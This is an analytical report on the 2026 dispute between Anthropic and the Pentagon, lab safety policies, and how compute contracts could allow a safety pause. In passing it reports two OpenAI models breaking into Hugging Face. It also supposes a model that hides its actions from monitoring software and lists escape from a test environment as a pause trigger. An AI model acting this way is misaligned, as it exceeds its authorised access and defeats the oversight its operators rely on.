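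Military staff used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, through Anthropic's partners. Its usage policy allowed some things that the commercial policy did not, such as offensive cyber operations. The Claude Gov policy prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI would choose a target and launch a strike by itself.

Anthropic could enforce these limits only through the contract. It could not see how the Department used Claude, and the monitoring software on Claude Gov could not block a request. Officials accepted similar limits for two years, during which they gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance and recorded no concern about it as a supplier.

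### The demand and the refusal

In autumn 2025 the Department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to remove most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to operate weapons on its own and that surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier.

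On February 24 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept the demand. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that excludes a supplier from sensitive government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused publicly on February 26.

The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, this ban would have stopped Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all sell to the military, from renting computers to Anthropic. Anthropic could have lost most of its computing power because of a dispute over two clauses. The government later conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority for this part of his order.

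Both men also expected Anthropic to keep supplying the Pentagon for up to six months while the department found a replacement. Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help. If Anthropic had discovered a serious fault in Claude Gov that month, it would have had to weigh that threat before withdrawing the model.

### Two designations and two courts

In early March the Department designated Anthropic under two different laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court.

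| | Section 3252 of the defence procurement code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct counts as a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
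| Ruling | Set aside on August 27 | Upheld on September 25, by two votes to one |

On March 26, the district court had already suspended the government actions challenged in its case. In August it ruled that Section 3252 covers covert sabotage, whereas Anthropic had stated its position openly. It also found that officials had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair hearing. The evidence included an email from Emil Michael, the official who negotiated with Anthropic. A day after the formal designation, he wrote that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

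The ruling did not lift the other designation, which the D.C. Circuit had declined to suspend in April, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Michael said in September that Anthropic was still designated a supply-chain risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026).

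The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) then upheld that designation. The majority held that the 2018 law does not require a bad motive. It also rejected the retaliation claim, because Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without punishment and the Department acted only when the company refused a contract term. "The nub of this dispute was contractual", the majority wrote, as quoted in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026).

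The two courts disagree about motive, but each account explains part of what happened. Anthropic's refusal explains why the Department acted when it did. Anger at the company's public statements better explains why Hegseth tried to cut it off from every military contractor instead of buying from someone else.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). Frazier argues that the majority relied on a dictionary for key points, although the law's history suggests Congress had different threats in mind (*Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026)). The court had not announced a decision by November 20. Morse expects the full court to take the case, since it has reversed rulings in favour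 of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026)).

### Why the military fears a supplier that can stop

Michael warned in a March memorandum that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". The general concern is reasonable. Commanders who plan an operation around a tool need to know that it will keep working, because people could die while staff switch to a substitute. Company executives also see little of the operation and do not answer to voters for its result.

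Two incidents made the concern more concrete. In one, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. Media reports linked the operation to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Department before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

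The other incident was a meeting in December 2025, where Michael says Anthropic's leaders told officials that they would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. If his account is accurate, the Department had good reason to reject that arrangement, since a unit under attack cannot wait for a supplier's approval.

However, Anthropic could not have stopped Claude during an operation, because once it had given a model to the Department or a contractor, it could not access, alter or shut down the installed copy. The government offered no evidence against this. Michael raised the danger of a shutdown in a declaration of March 17 but dropped the argument a week later, and government lawyers eventually said that real-time access was not the Department's "true concern".

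They argued instead that Anthropic could hide a change in a future version. The D.C. Circuit found this persuasive because the Department cannot keep using old models "trapped in amber". The majority also noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had blocked government users more than once. The district court describes only one such case, in which a public health agency was using the commercial version and Anthropic worked with it to solve the problem.

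The argument about future versions is stronger than the one about a shutdown, because no test can cover every situation in a war. But the Department tests each new version before use and decides when to install it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. These facts are better reasons for careful testing and a second supplier than for banning one company.

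At the May hearing, the government's lawyer spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines". Anthropic's lawyer replied that the Department could stop buying Claude if it did not trust the model (Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026)).

### Why a developer needs to be able to stop

A developer may learn that a model is unsafe before its customers do. Suppose Anthropic found that Claude sometimes mistook ambulances for military vehicles. The Department would be safer with a supplier that could withdraw that version than with one that had promised never to interrupt service.

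In that example, the military would probably want to stop too. Cases are harder when the customer benefits from a model and other people bear the risk. A surveillance system that collects too much about Americans may still work well for the agency that runs it. If only the customer can switch the model off, nobody in the arrangement has both the power and a strong reason to stop it.

One compromise would let the developer warn the Department and refuse to supply new versions, while the Department decided when to turn off the copies it already had. Anthropic's offer to help the Department move to another supplier came close to this. The compromise would protect an operation in progress, but an unsafe model could keep running for months. Anthropic already could not pause service on these systems, just as OpenAI probably cannot switch off Microsoft's copies of its models.

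### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on February 27, the day Anthropic's deadline expired. It published some of the agreement's wording and answers to common questions in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), and added stricter language on surveillance three days later.

| Question | What OpenAI has published | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides what is lawful? | The Department may use the system "for all lawful purposes"; the text names no judge of lawfulness | How the two sides settle a disagreement |
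| When may AI direct weapons? | Not independently where law, regulation or Department policy requires human control | What happens if the Department relaxes its policy |
| Is domestic surveillance allowed? | Not if it is intentional, even with data bought commercially | Who judges intent, and what happens after accidental collection |
| Do later changes in law or policy count? | OpenAI says that today's standards continue to apply | Whether the wording achieves this |
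| Who may suspend the service? | No clause; OpenAI says it has "full discretion" over its safety software | Whether it may use that software to block the service entirely |
| Who may terminate? | OpenAI says it could do so if the Department violates the terms | Notice periods, the Department's rights, and any right for OpenAI to leave without a violation |

In practice, the Department would probably decide for itself whether a use was lawful, and OpenAI would have to object afterwards. Anthropic's two limits did not depend on that judgment, because they applied even to lawful uses.

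OpenAI seems too confident in its answer about later policy changes. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) highlights the words "for all lawful purposes, consistent with applicable law". A court could easily read "applicable" to mean the law in force when the Department uses the system. The contract cites the January 2023 version of one Pentagon directive, but only for its rules on testing. The clause about human control refers only to "Department policy", with no date. If the Department stopped requiring human control, it could argue that the ban on autonomous weapons had narrowed accordingly.

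OpenAI may nevertheless be better able to stop its models in practice than Anthropic was. It provides them only through the cloud, runs the safety software itself, and could presumably tighten its classifiers within hours to block a dangerous use. The Pentagon therefore seems to have accepted live control by OpenAI that it had wrongly believed Anthropic had. Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safety layer as "safety theater" in an internal memo, though he wrote it within hours of losing Anthropic's own deal.

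OpenAI has not published the full contract, so outsiders cannot tell whether it promises uninterrupted service. Standard federal procurement contracts let the government terminate for convenience and require the supplier to keep performing during a dispute. If this contract includes that duty, OpenAI might breach it by stopping work, even if it believed the Department had violated the terms first.

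### Whether the Defense Production Act could compel supply

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept national defence orders and fill them first. Hegseth chose the supply-chain designation instead, so neither court had to decide whether the Act could force a developer to supply an AI model. That probably depends on what the government demanded.

The government's case would be strongest if it wanted a model the lab was still selling to others. Rules under the Act allow a supplier to reject an order if the buyer will not accept the supplier's usual terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that its usage limits were among those terms. The government would reply that the exception covers only ordinary commercial matters such as price and payment, and a court might well defer to the government on a question of national security.

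If the lab had withdrawn the model from everyone, it could invoke another exception, for products it does not supply. That argument would be less convincing if the lab still ran the model internally, because the government could point out that making another copy would cost almost nothing.

The most doubtful use of the Act would be to order a lab to train a more capable model. The Act mainly gives military orders priority for things companies already make. A new model requires years of research choices and the cooperation of skilled staff, who could resign. So the Act might end a service pause, and perhaps a release pause, but it is poorly suited to ending a training pause.

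Wilfully disobeying an order under the Act is a crime. The Act also protects companies that obey from claims for damages, so a lab that diverted computing power to the military would probably owe its other customers nothing for the delay.

### How the September ruling could apply to a pause

A lab that withdrew an unsafe model might fit the 2018 law's definition of a supply-chain risk better than Anthropic did. The definition covers anyone who may "manipulate" a product's distribution, maintenance or retirement, among other things, so as to "deny" its use. The majority wrote that the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why", and by that logic a sincere safety reason would not protect the lab.

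The law less clearly covers a refusal to release a new version, although the majority's remark about old models suggests that the judges might be sympathetic to the Department. The law would be hardest to apply to a training pause, because there is no finished product to manipulate.

The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, would have limited the law to deceptive and subversive acts. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation. The trade association CCIA shares some of this concern, warning in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) of greater uncertainty for contractors.

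The designation would do little immediate harm to a lab that had withdrawn all its models, since the lab would have nothing to sell to the military anyway. But a lab that withdrew one dangerous model and kept selling the rest could lose its military business for all of them. The designation therefore penalizes the narrower pause more, which is usually easier for a lab to justify and afford.

### Penalties outside the contract

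Losing the Pentagon contract alone would barely have affected Anthropic's finances, because it was worth at most about $100 million a year, or 0.15% of the company's annual sales at the third-quarter rate. But Anthropic told the district court that the government's wider measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than 100 business customers contacted the company with concerns, and one partner switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

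Anthropic made the estimate and had reason to emphasise the harm, but the government did not rebut it. The March injunction then blocked most of the measures, and Anthropic's sales grew rapidly for the rest of the year. The actual loss was probably much smaller than the company had feared, but it could not have counted on that when it refused the Pentagon's demand.

A safety carve-out would not have solved this problem, because Hegseth's penalties did not depend on a breach of contract. He used procurement law and public threats, and in June the Commerce Department used export controls. Other customers cannot punish a lab in these ways, so a lab that wants to pause has to consider the government separately.

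The dispute may still make Anthropic's ordinary contracts stricter, if customers demand the extra protections its S-1 warns about. A customer guaranteed continued access to Claude could claim compensation when Anthropic withdraws a model, even if the government raises no objection.

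## Existing clauses and policies that allow a safety halt

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published policies under which they would halt work on a dangerous model, but each company can rewrite its own policy. A contract clause allowing a safety halt would also bind the supplier or customer. Drug companies commonly include such clauses in their contracts, but no public account of an AI computing contract describes one that a lab could use.

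### Anthropic's 2023 promise

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, sorted models into safety levels and listed the safeguards each level required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

Anthropic also said in the policy that it would "manage our plans and finances to support a pause in model training" if one proved necessary, or to support a long delay between training and release. To keep that promise, it would have had to avoid fixed costs that it could cover only by selling better models.

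The promise was weaker for models already in use. If a released model turned out to be more capable than tests had shown, Anthropic would stop offering it to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. It told businesses that the policy would not disrupt the availability of its products.

According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a commentary from June 2026, Anthropic always reserved a right in its policy to revise the commitments if other developers did not match them. But the main promise was still in version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2025), which described it as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

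### Why Anthropic dropped it

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed the unilateral promise. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused could no longer do safety research on leading models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

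According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and some concluded that no lab's safety commitments were worth anything. GovAI, a research group, was more sympathetic. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* reports that GovAI accepted the argument about competitors and found that Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguard. But GovAI warned that companies that had copied Anthropic's policy might now copy the retreat.

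*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* argues that Anthropic withdrew its promise because of the company's growth. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion when it made the promise and $380 billion when it withdrew it, and investors had put in money expecting it to keep growing.

The timing of the computing contracts gives that explanation some support, since Anthropic signed its minimum-spend agreements with Google and Amazon in March and April 2026, soon after the change. No public evidence shows that the contracts caused the change. But $231 billion of minimum payments, with no exit for a voluntary pause, would have been hard to reconcile with the 2023 promise about finances.

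### What Anthropic promises now

On December 2, 2026, Anthropic still listed version 3.4, from July, as the latest. Its promises to delay depend on what competitors do:

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
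| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | Match or exceed their safety, and delay until it can |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, "highly capable" refers to a threshold for automated AI research, roughly the point at which AI has doubled the pace of AI progress. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic said on November 10 that it had met this threshold, based on its expectations for future models rather than its observations of current ones.

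That announcement probably did not oblige Anthropic to delay anything. OpenAI is too close behind for Anthropic to have clear evidence of a lasting lead, and there is no strong evidence that every competitor has contained catastrophic risk.

In April, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought appropriate, but this freedom does not reduce what it owes its suppliers.

### The halts of 2026

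Anthropic used that freedom in November to delay pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Dario Amodei said the delay was meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He said no safety incident had prompted it.

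Amodei described the six-week delay as applying to pretraining, although CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) presents it as a delay to a release. He announced a separate pause in releasing new frontier models until Anthropic had improved the classifiers that detect misuse, and said the company had limited employees' use of one model. Anthropic will also try waiting two weeks before using a new frontier model to help train future ones.

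In the year to September 2027, an average of about $8 billion of Anthropic's computing commitments would fall due every six weeks. The delay probably wasted only a small part of that, because Anthropic could move the machines to other work, including the later stages of training. For the same reason, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was a real pause or just a normal gap between training runs. Outsiders cannot tell without knowing what Anthropic had planned for November.

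*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on news of the pause, so investors did not seem worried. They might react differently to an indefinite halt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but argues for slowing it down. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely.

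OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after two of its models broke into Hugging Face in July, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. In August, Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model* that OpenAI was slowing both development and releases because of security and alignment concerns.

No report suggests that either company needed a supplier's permission or asked for lower bills. Short halts like these can fit within existing contracts. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making superintelligent AI safe will probably require many years of slowdown. Even if sales held steady, Anthropic's money would last only about four years under its current commitments.

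### What other developers have promised

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the safety policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions like pausing development, and often left unclear who had the final say.

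The study assessed companies' written policies, not their conduct, and it predates version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy. The next table lists the main halt terms in four other developers' 2025 policies, some of which may have changed since.

| Developer | When it would halt | How firm the wording was |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A model reaches "Critical" capability before OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Halt further development, though OpenAI could adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards |
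| Google DeepMind | Available safeguards may not be enough for a model's risks | The response "may" include putting development or deployment on hold |
| Meta | A model reaches "critical" risk that Meta cannot reduce | Stop development; a model at the lower "high" level would not go on general release |
| xAI | Keeping a system running would materially and unjustifiably raise the chance of a catastrophe | Shut the system down temporarily |

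OpenAI's policy was the first of these to face a clear test. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed early evidence that a model called Astra might be Critical because of its hacking ability. *Path to Astra* confirmed this on September 1 and described stronger safeguards for the model's release.

OpenAI was rewriting the policy at the same time (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Its new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs. A supplier could reasonably hesitate to accept a payment holiday that depended on a threshold the customer was still revising.

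In November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* went further and proposed shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. It offers these limits as a starting point for common standards, so they do not yet oblige the company to stop.

### Whether the law enforces these policies

California's SB 53 gives safety policies some legal force by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and allowing fines of up to $1 million each time they violate it. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear. The maximum fine is less than eight minutes' worth of Anthropic's computing commitments.

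Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and uses a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with California's SB 53. If Anthropic broke a promise to delay, the state could probably fine it only if the compliance framework contained the same promise.

A lab whose legal framework includes a firm rule requiring a halt might tell a supplier that the law required it to stop. The supplier could reply that the lab had written the rule itself, and that it applied to training, not to paying rent.

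### OpenAI's assist clause

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within the next two years.

The clause was meant to prevent a race in which developers had no time for safety precautions. But OpenAI would decide whether a competitor qualified, and it would have strong commercial reasons to say no. OpenAI has not publicly invoked the clause, although by late 2026 some forecasters expected AI that could replace the best human researchers to arrive within about a year.

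The Charter does not bind Microsoft or OpenAI's suppliers. If OpenAI applied the clause, it would still owe money to Oracle, CoreWeave and its other suppliers. If it wanted to give its reserved CoreWeave machines to the project it was helping, it would need CoreWeave's consent to transfer the contract. Microsoft would keep its licence to OpenAI's existing models.

### Why a policy does not bind a supplier

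A contract binds its parties only to the terms they agreed to. When Amazon reserves a data centre for Anthropic, it does not agree to Anthropic's safety policy. Large commercial contracts usually include a clause stating that the written contract is the entire agreement, so Anthropic could not easily argue that Amazon had accepted the policy by knowing about it.

Publishing a pause policy could weaken a lab's legal position, because courts rarely excuse a party from a contract over an event it foresaw. If a lab published the conditions under which it would pause and then signed a ten-year minimum commitment without an exception for them, it would struggle to argue that the pause was unforeseen.

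The lab and its supplier can solve this by having their contract refer to the policy. Anthropic's customer contracts incorporate its usage rules in a similar way. But Anthropic has issued five versions of its scaling policy in 2026. A supplier would probably accept only a fixed version, since otherwise the lab could rewrite the policy to avoid paying.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer could raise concerns about contracts that limit the company's ability to pause, because the officer reviews major contracts for consistency with the current Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy gives "deployment partnerships" as an example, so it is unclear whether the review covers computing contracts. The officer would have good grounds to object to a contract that required Anthropic to release every new model. A large minimum payment is harder to object to, because it makes a pause expensive without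 forbidding it.

### Safety terms in known AI contracts

No public account of Anthropic's agreements with Google, Amazon, Microsoft, SpaceX or Broadcom mentions a right to suspend payments on safety grounds. The public parts of OpenAI's contract with CoreWeave do not give OpenAI such a right either. Such a right could still exist in redacted or unpublished text.

The known safety terms concern how models are used. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon leaves OpenAI in control of its safety software, and Microsoft's 2025 licence required "appropriate safety guardrails" for models developed after AGI. Neither term reduces what a lab owes for computers. Musk claims a right to take back SpaceX's machines, but that right would belong to the supplier, not the lab.

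### How drug licences handle a safety halt

In drug development, as in AI development, a company may spend years on a product before discovering that it is dangerous. A small company often licenses an experimental drug to a larger one, which pays for the trials. If the company running a trial finds that the drug poses an unreasonable and significant risk to participants, US rules require it to stop the trial within five working days of deciding that the trial should end.

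Many drug licensing agreements let the larger company terminate for safety reasons on shorter notice than it would need to terminate for convenience. The agreement may define a safety reason as a reasonable belief, based on animal studies or serious side effects in people, that the drug could cause unacceptable harm. The company running the trials usually makes that judgment, sometimes after consulting a joint committee.

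A temporary suspension often relies on a different clause, in which the larger company normally promises "commercially reasonable efforts" to develop the drug. Contracts commonly list safety among the factors that determine what is reasonable, so a company that suspends a trial to investigate a death can argue that it is still keeping its promise.

Payments stop because most of them depend on progress. Suppose a larger company licenses a drug from a smaller one and agrees to pay $50 million at signing, $100 million when the final trials begin and $200 million on approval. If the drug damages patients' livers in an early trial, the larger company can stop development without owing the last two payments. It usually still has to pay bills already due and help wind down the trial safely, and the smaller company often gets back the rights to the drug.

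Outside experts can make a halt more credible. In September 2020, AstraZeneca paused trials of its COVID-19 vaccine after a participant fell ill, although governments had already ordered large quantities. Independent reviewers examined the case, and the British trial resumed within about a week and the American one in late October.

### Rent on a grounded aircraft

Under an aircraft lease, the airline bears almost all of the risk that the plane can't fly. The lease usually contains a "hell or high water" clause, so an airline that has accepted a plane owes rent even if the plane is unsafe to fly or a government grounds it.

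Olympic Airlines tested this rule after leasing a Boeing 737 in 2008. Greek regulators withdrew the plane's certificate of airworthiness within weeks of delivery because of defects, and Olympic stopped paying. In 2013 an English appeal court held that Olympic still owed the rent. The airline had signed a document accepting the plane, so it could no longer argue that the plane had arrived in poor condition.

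The same problem arose on a larger scale when regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019. The US ban lasted until November 2020. Airlines generally remained liable for rent on their leased planes, but they could seek compensation from Boeing, which had designed them. A lab that stopped because its own model was dangerous would have no separate manufacturer to seek compensation from.

### What AI contracts could borrow

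With little change, AI contracts could adopt the drug industry's separate right to exit for safety reasons, and its practice of letting the company with the test results decide, provided that it has reasonable grounds. Independent reviewers would help persuade a supplier that the lab was not using safety as an excuse to escape an expensive contract. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic already gives "employee-like access" to outside evaluators such as METR, which tests AI models, so some of the expertise needed is available.

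The payment terms would be harder to copy. A drug licensor can often wait for later payments because the licensee is paying for the trials. A cloud supplier has already bought chips and leased buildings for its customer, so a clause that cancelled the rent would leave it with the loss. The supplier might accept a delay for data centres it has not yet built, or lower payments once it finds another customer. Returning the machines would resemble returning drug rights, but the new customer might use them to train the kind of model that had worried the lab.

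Google and Amazon could apply the milestone approach more easily to the money they have promised Anthropic. They could extend the deadline for a revenue or capacity target by the length of a safety pause. As shareholders, they would benefit if the pause prevented a disaster that would have destroyed Anthropic's value.

Anthropic's Broadcom lease is probably more like an aircraft lease, because outside lenders depend on the rent and most of them would gain little from Anthropic's later success. They would probably refuse a suspension unless someone else covered the payments. Broadcom's notes already provide some of that cover, because they let Anthropic postpone rent without giving a safety reason.

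## How a safety suspension clause could be drafted

A safety suspension clause is a safety carve-out with a time limit. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". A commercial contract also has to settle which duties stop and who pays for machines left idle during the suspension.

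Suppose a lab has promised to pay a cloud supplier at least $12 billion a year for seven years. The lab discovers that its newest model can hide its actions from monitoring software, and wants to stop training more capable models for six months. Without a suspension clause, the lab would still owe $6 billion for that period.

### The trigger

| Trigger | Main advantage | How someone could abuse it |
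|---|---|---|
| The lab's own finding | The lab sees its test results first and can act the same day | The lab calls a fall in demand a safety pause |
| An outside evaluator's finding | The supplier has more reason to trust it | The lab picks a friendly evaluator or hides evidence from a strict one |
| A government order | It is easy to prove | The lab lobbies for an order to escape its bills |
| An industry-wide pause | The lab does not fall behind its competitors | Labs restrict supply together to raise prices |

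A contract could combine the first two. The lab's own finding would start a suspension of up to 30 days, and only an outside evaluator could extend it. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) suggests a similar rule for an outside supervisor of AI labs, which could order a short emergency stop but would need a separate body's approval to extend it. In the example, a lab that made up a danger could suspend only $1 billion of payments before the evaluator examined its claim.

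The definition of danger matters as much as the choice of trigger. A phrase like "safety concerns" would cover almost anything, while a fixed list of tests would miss a danger nobody anticipated. The clause could list specific events, such as a model failing an agreed test or breaking out of a test environment, and add a general category for other dangers, for which the lab must produce stronger evidence.

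A suspension clause triggered by government orders should cover orders to the lab as well as orders to the data centre. OpenAI's contract with CoreWeave gives fee relief only when the machines themselves stop working.

### Who certifies it

Google, Amazon and Microsoft compete with the labs that rent their machines, so a lab will not want to show them detailed evidence about its best model. An evaluator could examine the evidence and give the supplier only a short certificate stating the type of danger, the work that must stop and whether the lab withheld anything.

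METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how this might work. METR shared its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether METR's findings depended on it. A supplier that stood to lose billions of dollars might want more than that, such as a second evaluator with access to the same evidence.

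Reasonable grounds, recorded in writing before the suspension starts, would be a more practical standard of proof than certainty. METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to read it. A clause that required proof of danger would therefore rarely apply in time.

Who pays the evaluator also affects its judgment. If the supplier pays, the evaluator has a reason to refuse to approve a suspension, and if the lab can dismiss the evaluator, the supplier will suspect that it approved the suspension as a favour to the lab. The two companies could instead share the cost equally and appoint the evaluator for a fixed term.

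### Which duties stop

A training pause should suspend only the minimum payments for training machines and any duty to accept new ones. The lab would still pay for data storage and the machines that serve its customers, and would pay any bills already due. The contract should also state that a suspension is not a breach and does not let the supplier terminate.

Labs often run training and customer requests on the same pool of machines, so the contract needs a way to separate them. It could use the average share of the pool devoted to training over the previous six months. A shorter period would make it easier for a lab to relabel customer machines as training machines just before a suspension.

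Outsiders may soon be able to check such figures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company allocates its computing power. Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators working inside the company monitor such measures, so they could also confirm that training had stopped.

### How long it lasts and how work resumes

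The supplier needs a time limit so it can plan. The contract could allow a suspension of six months, with one extension of up to six more if the evaluator issues a new certificate. After a year, either side could end the suspended part of the contract for a payment agreed in advance.

A lab might fix the problem in two months but find that the supplier has rented the machines to someone else until the sixth month. Renting them out for shorter periods would bring them back sooner but might earn less. A reasonable compromise is for the lab to give 60 days' notice and take the machines back in stages.

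The lab should write down at the start what it must finish before it can resume. Rosenbacke and colleagues call for a similar rule before each major step in development, covering tests, unresolved uncertainties and reviews of serious incidents. The evaluator would then have to confirm that the lab had met these conditions. The supplier should have no say in that decision, because it would want full rent payments to resume. If the lab resumed training without confirmation, it would owe the minimum for the whole period.

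### Sharing the cost of six idle months

In the example, the lab spends the full $12 billion a year on training machines. During the six-month suspension, the supplier rents 60% of them to other customers at the contract price and earns $3.6 billion. The lab pays the remaining $2.4 billion. Since it is paying full price for the other 40%, it should be free to use them for safety research or serving customers.

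The contract then runs six months longer. The lab pays $86.4 billion instead of $84 billion and gets its seven full years of use. The supplier receives $90 billion over seven and a half years, including the $3.6 billion from other customers, so it gets the yearly rate it was promised.

By the eighth year, however, the original chips would be old, and $6 billion could be far above the market price for six months of their use. The lab could ask to spend the $6 billion on newer machines instead.

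The lab's bill depends heavily on the rental market:

| What happens during the six months | Supplier earns from others | Lab pays |
|---|---|---|
| 60% rented at the contract price | $3.6 billion | $2.4 billion |
| The same, after one empty month | $3.0 billion | $3.0 billion |
| 60% rented at 80% of the contract price | $2.9 billion | $3.1 billion |
| 20% rented at half the contract price | $0.6 billion | $5.4 billion |
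| 60% rented at double the contract price | $7.2 billion | Nothing |

The last case is realistic, because in 2026 some short-term rentals cost more than twice as much as five-year contracts. The supplier would make $1.2 billion more than if the lab had never paused, so the contract should say who keeps the surplus. Giving the supplier half would encourage it to look hard for new customers, while too large a share for the lab would let it profit from pausing.

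The lab may not want a competitor to train a more powerful model on the machines it gave up. It could ask the supplier to rent them only for other work, but that would leave fewer potential customers. If the supplier could then rent out only 30% of the machines, the lab would pay $4.2 billion instead of $2.4 billion. A promise not to supply a competitor could also raise antitrust problems.

### When a lab disguises weak demand as danger

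A supplier would worry most that a customer that had ordered too much capacity would invent a safety problem to avoid paying for it. If the lab loses customers and needs only 40% of its machines, under an ordinary minimum it pays $3.6 billion over six months for capacity it doesn't need. If it falsely claims a danger and the supplier finds new customers for the other 60%, the lab saves all of that money.

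The supplier loses little in that case, because other customers are paying the contract price. It would be hurt if demand for computing had fallen everywhere, but then it could rent out few of the machines, so the lab would still owe most of the money. In the table's weakest market, a false claim would save the lab only $0.6 billion. Tying the lab's bill to the supplier's actual rental income therefore does more to prevent abuse than any inquiry into the lab's motives. A clause that only stopped the rent and extended the contract would let the lab postpone $6 billion in any market.

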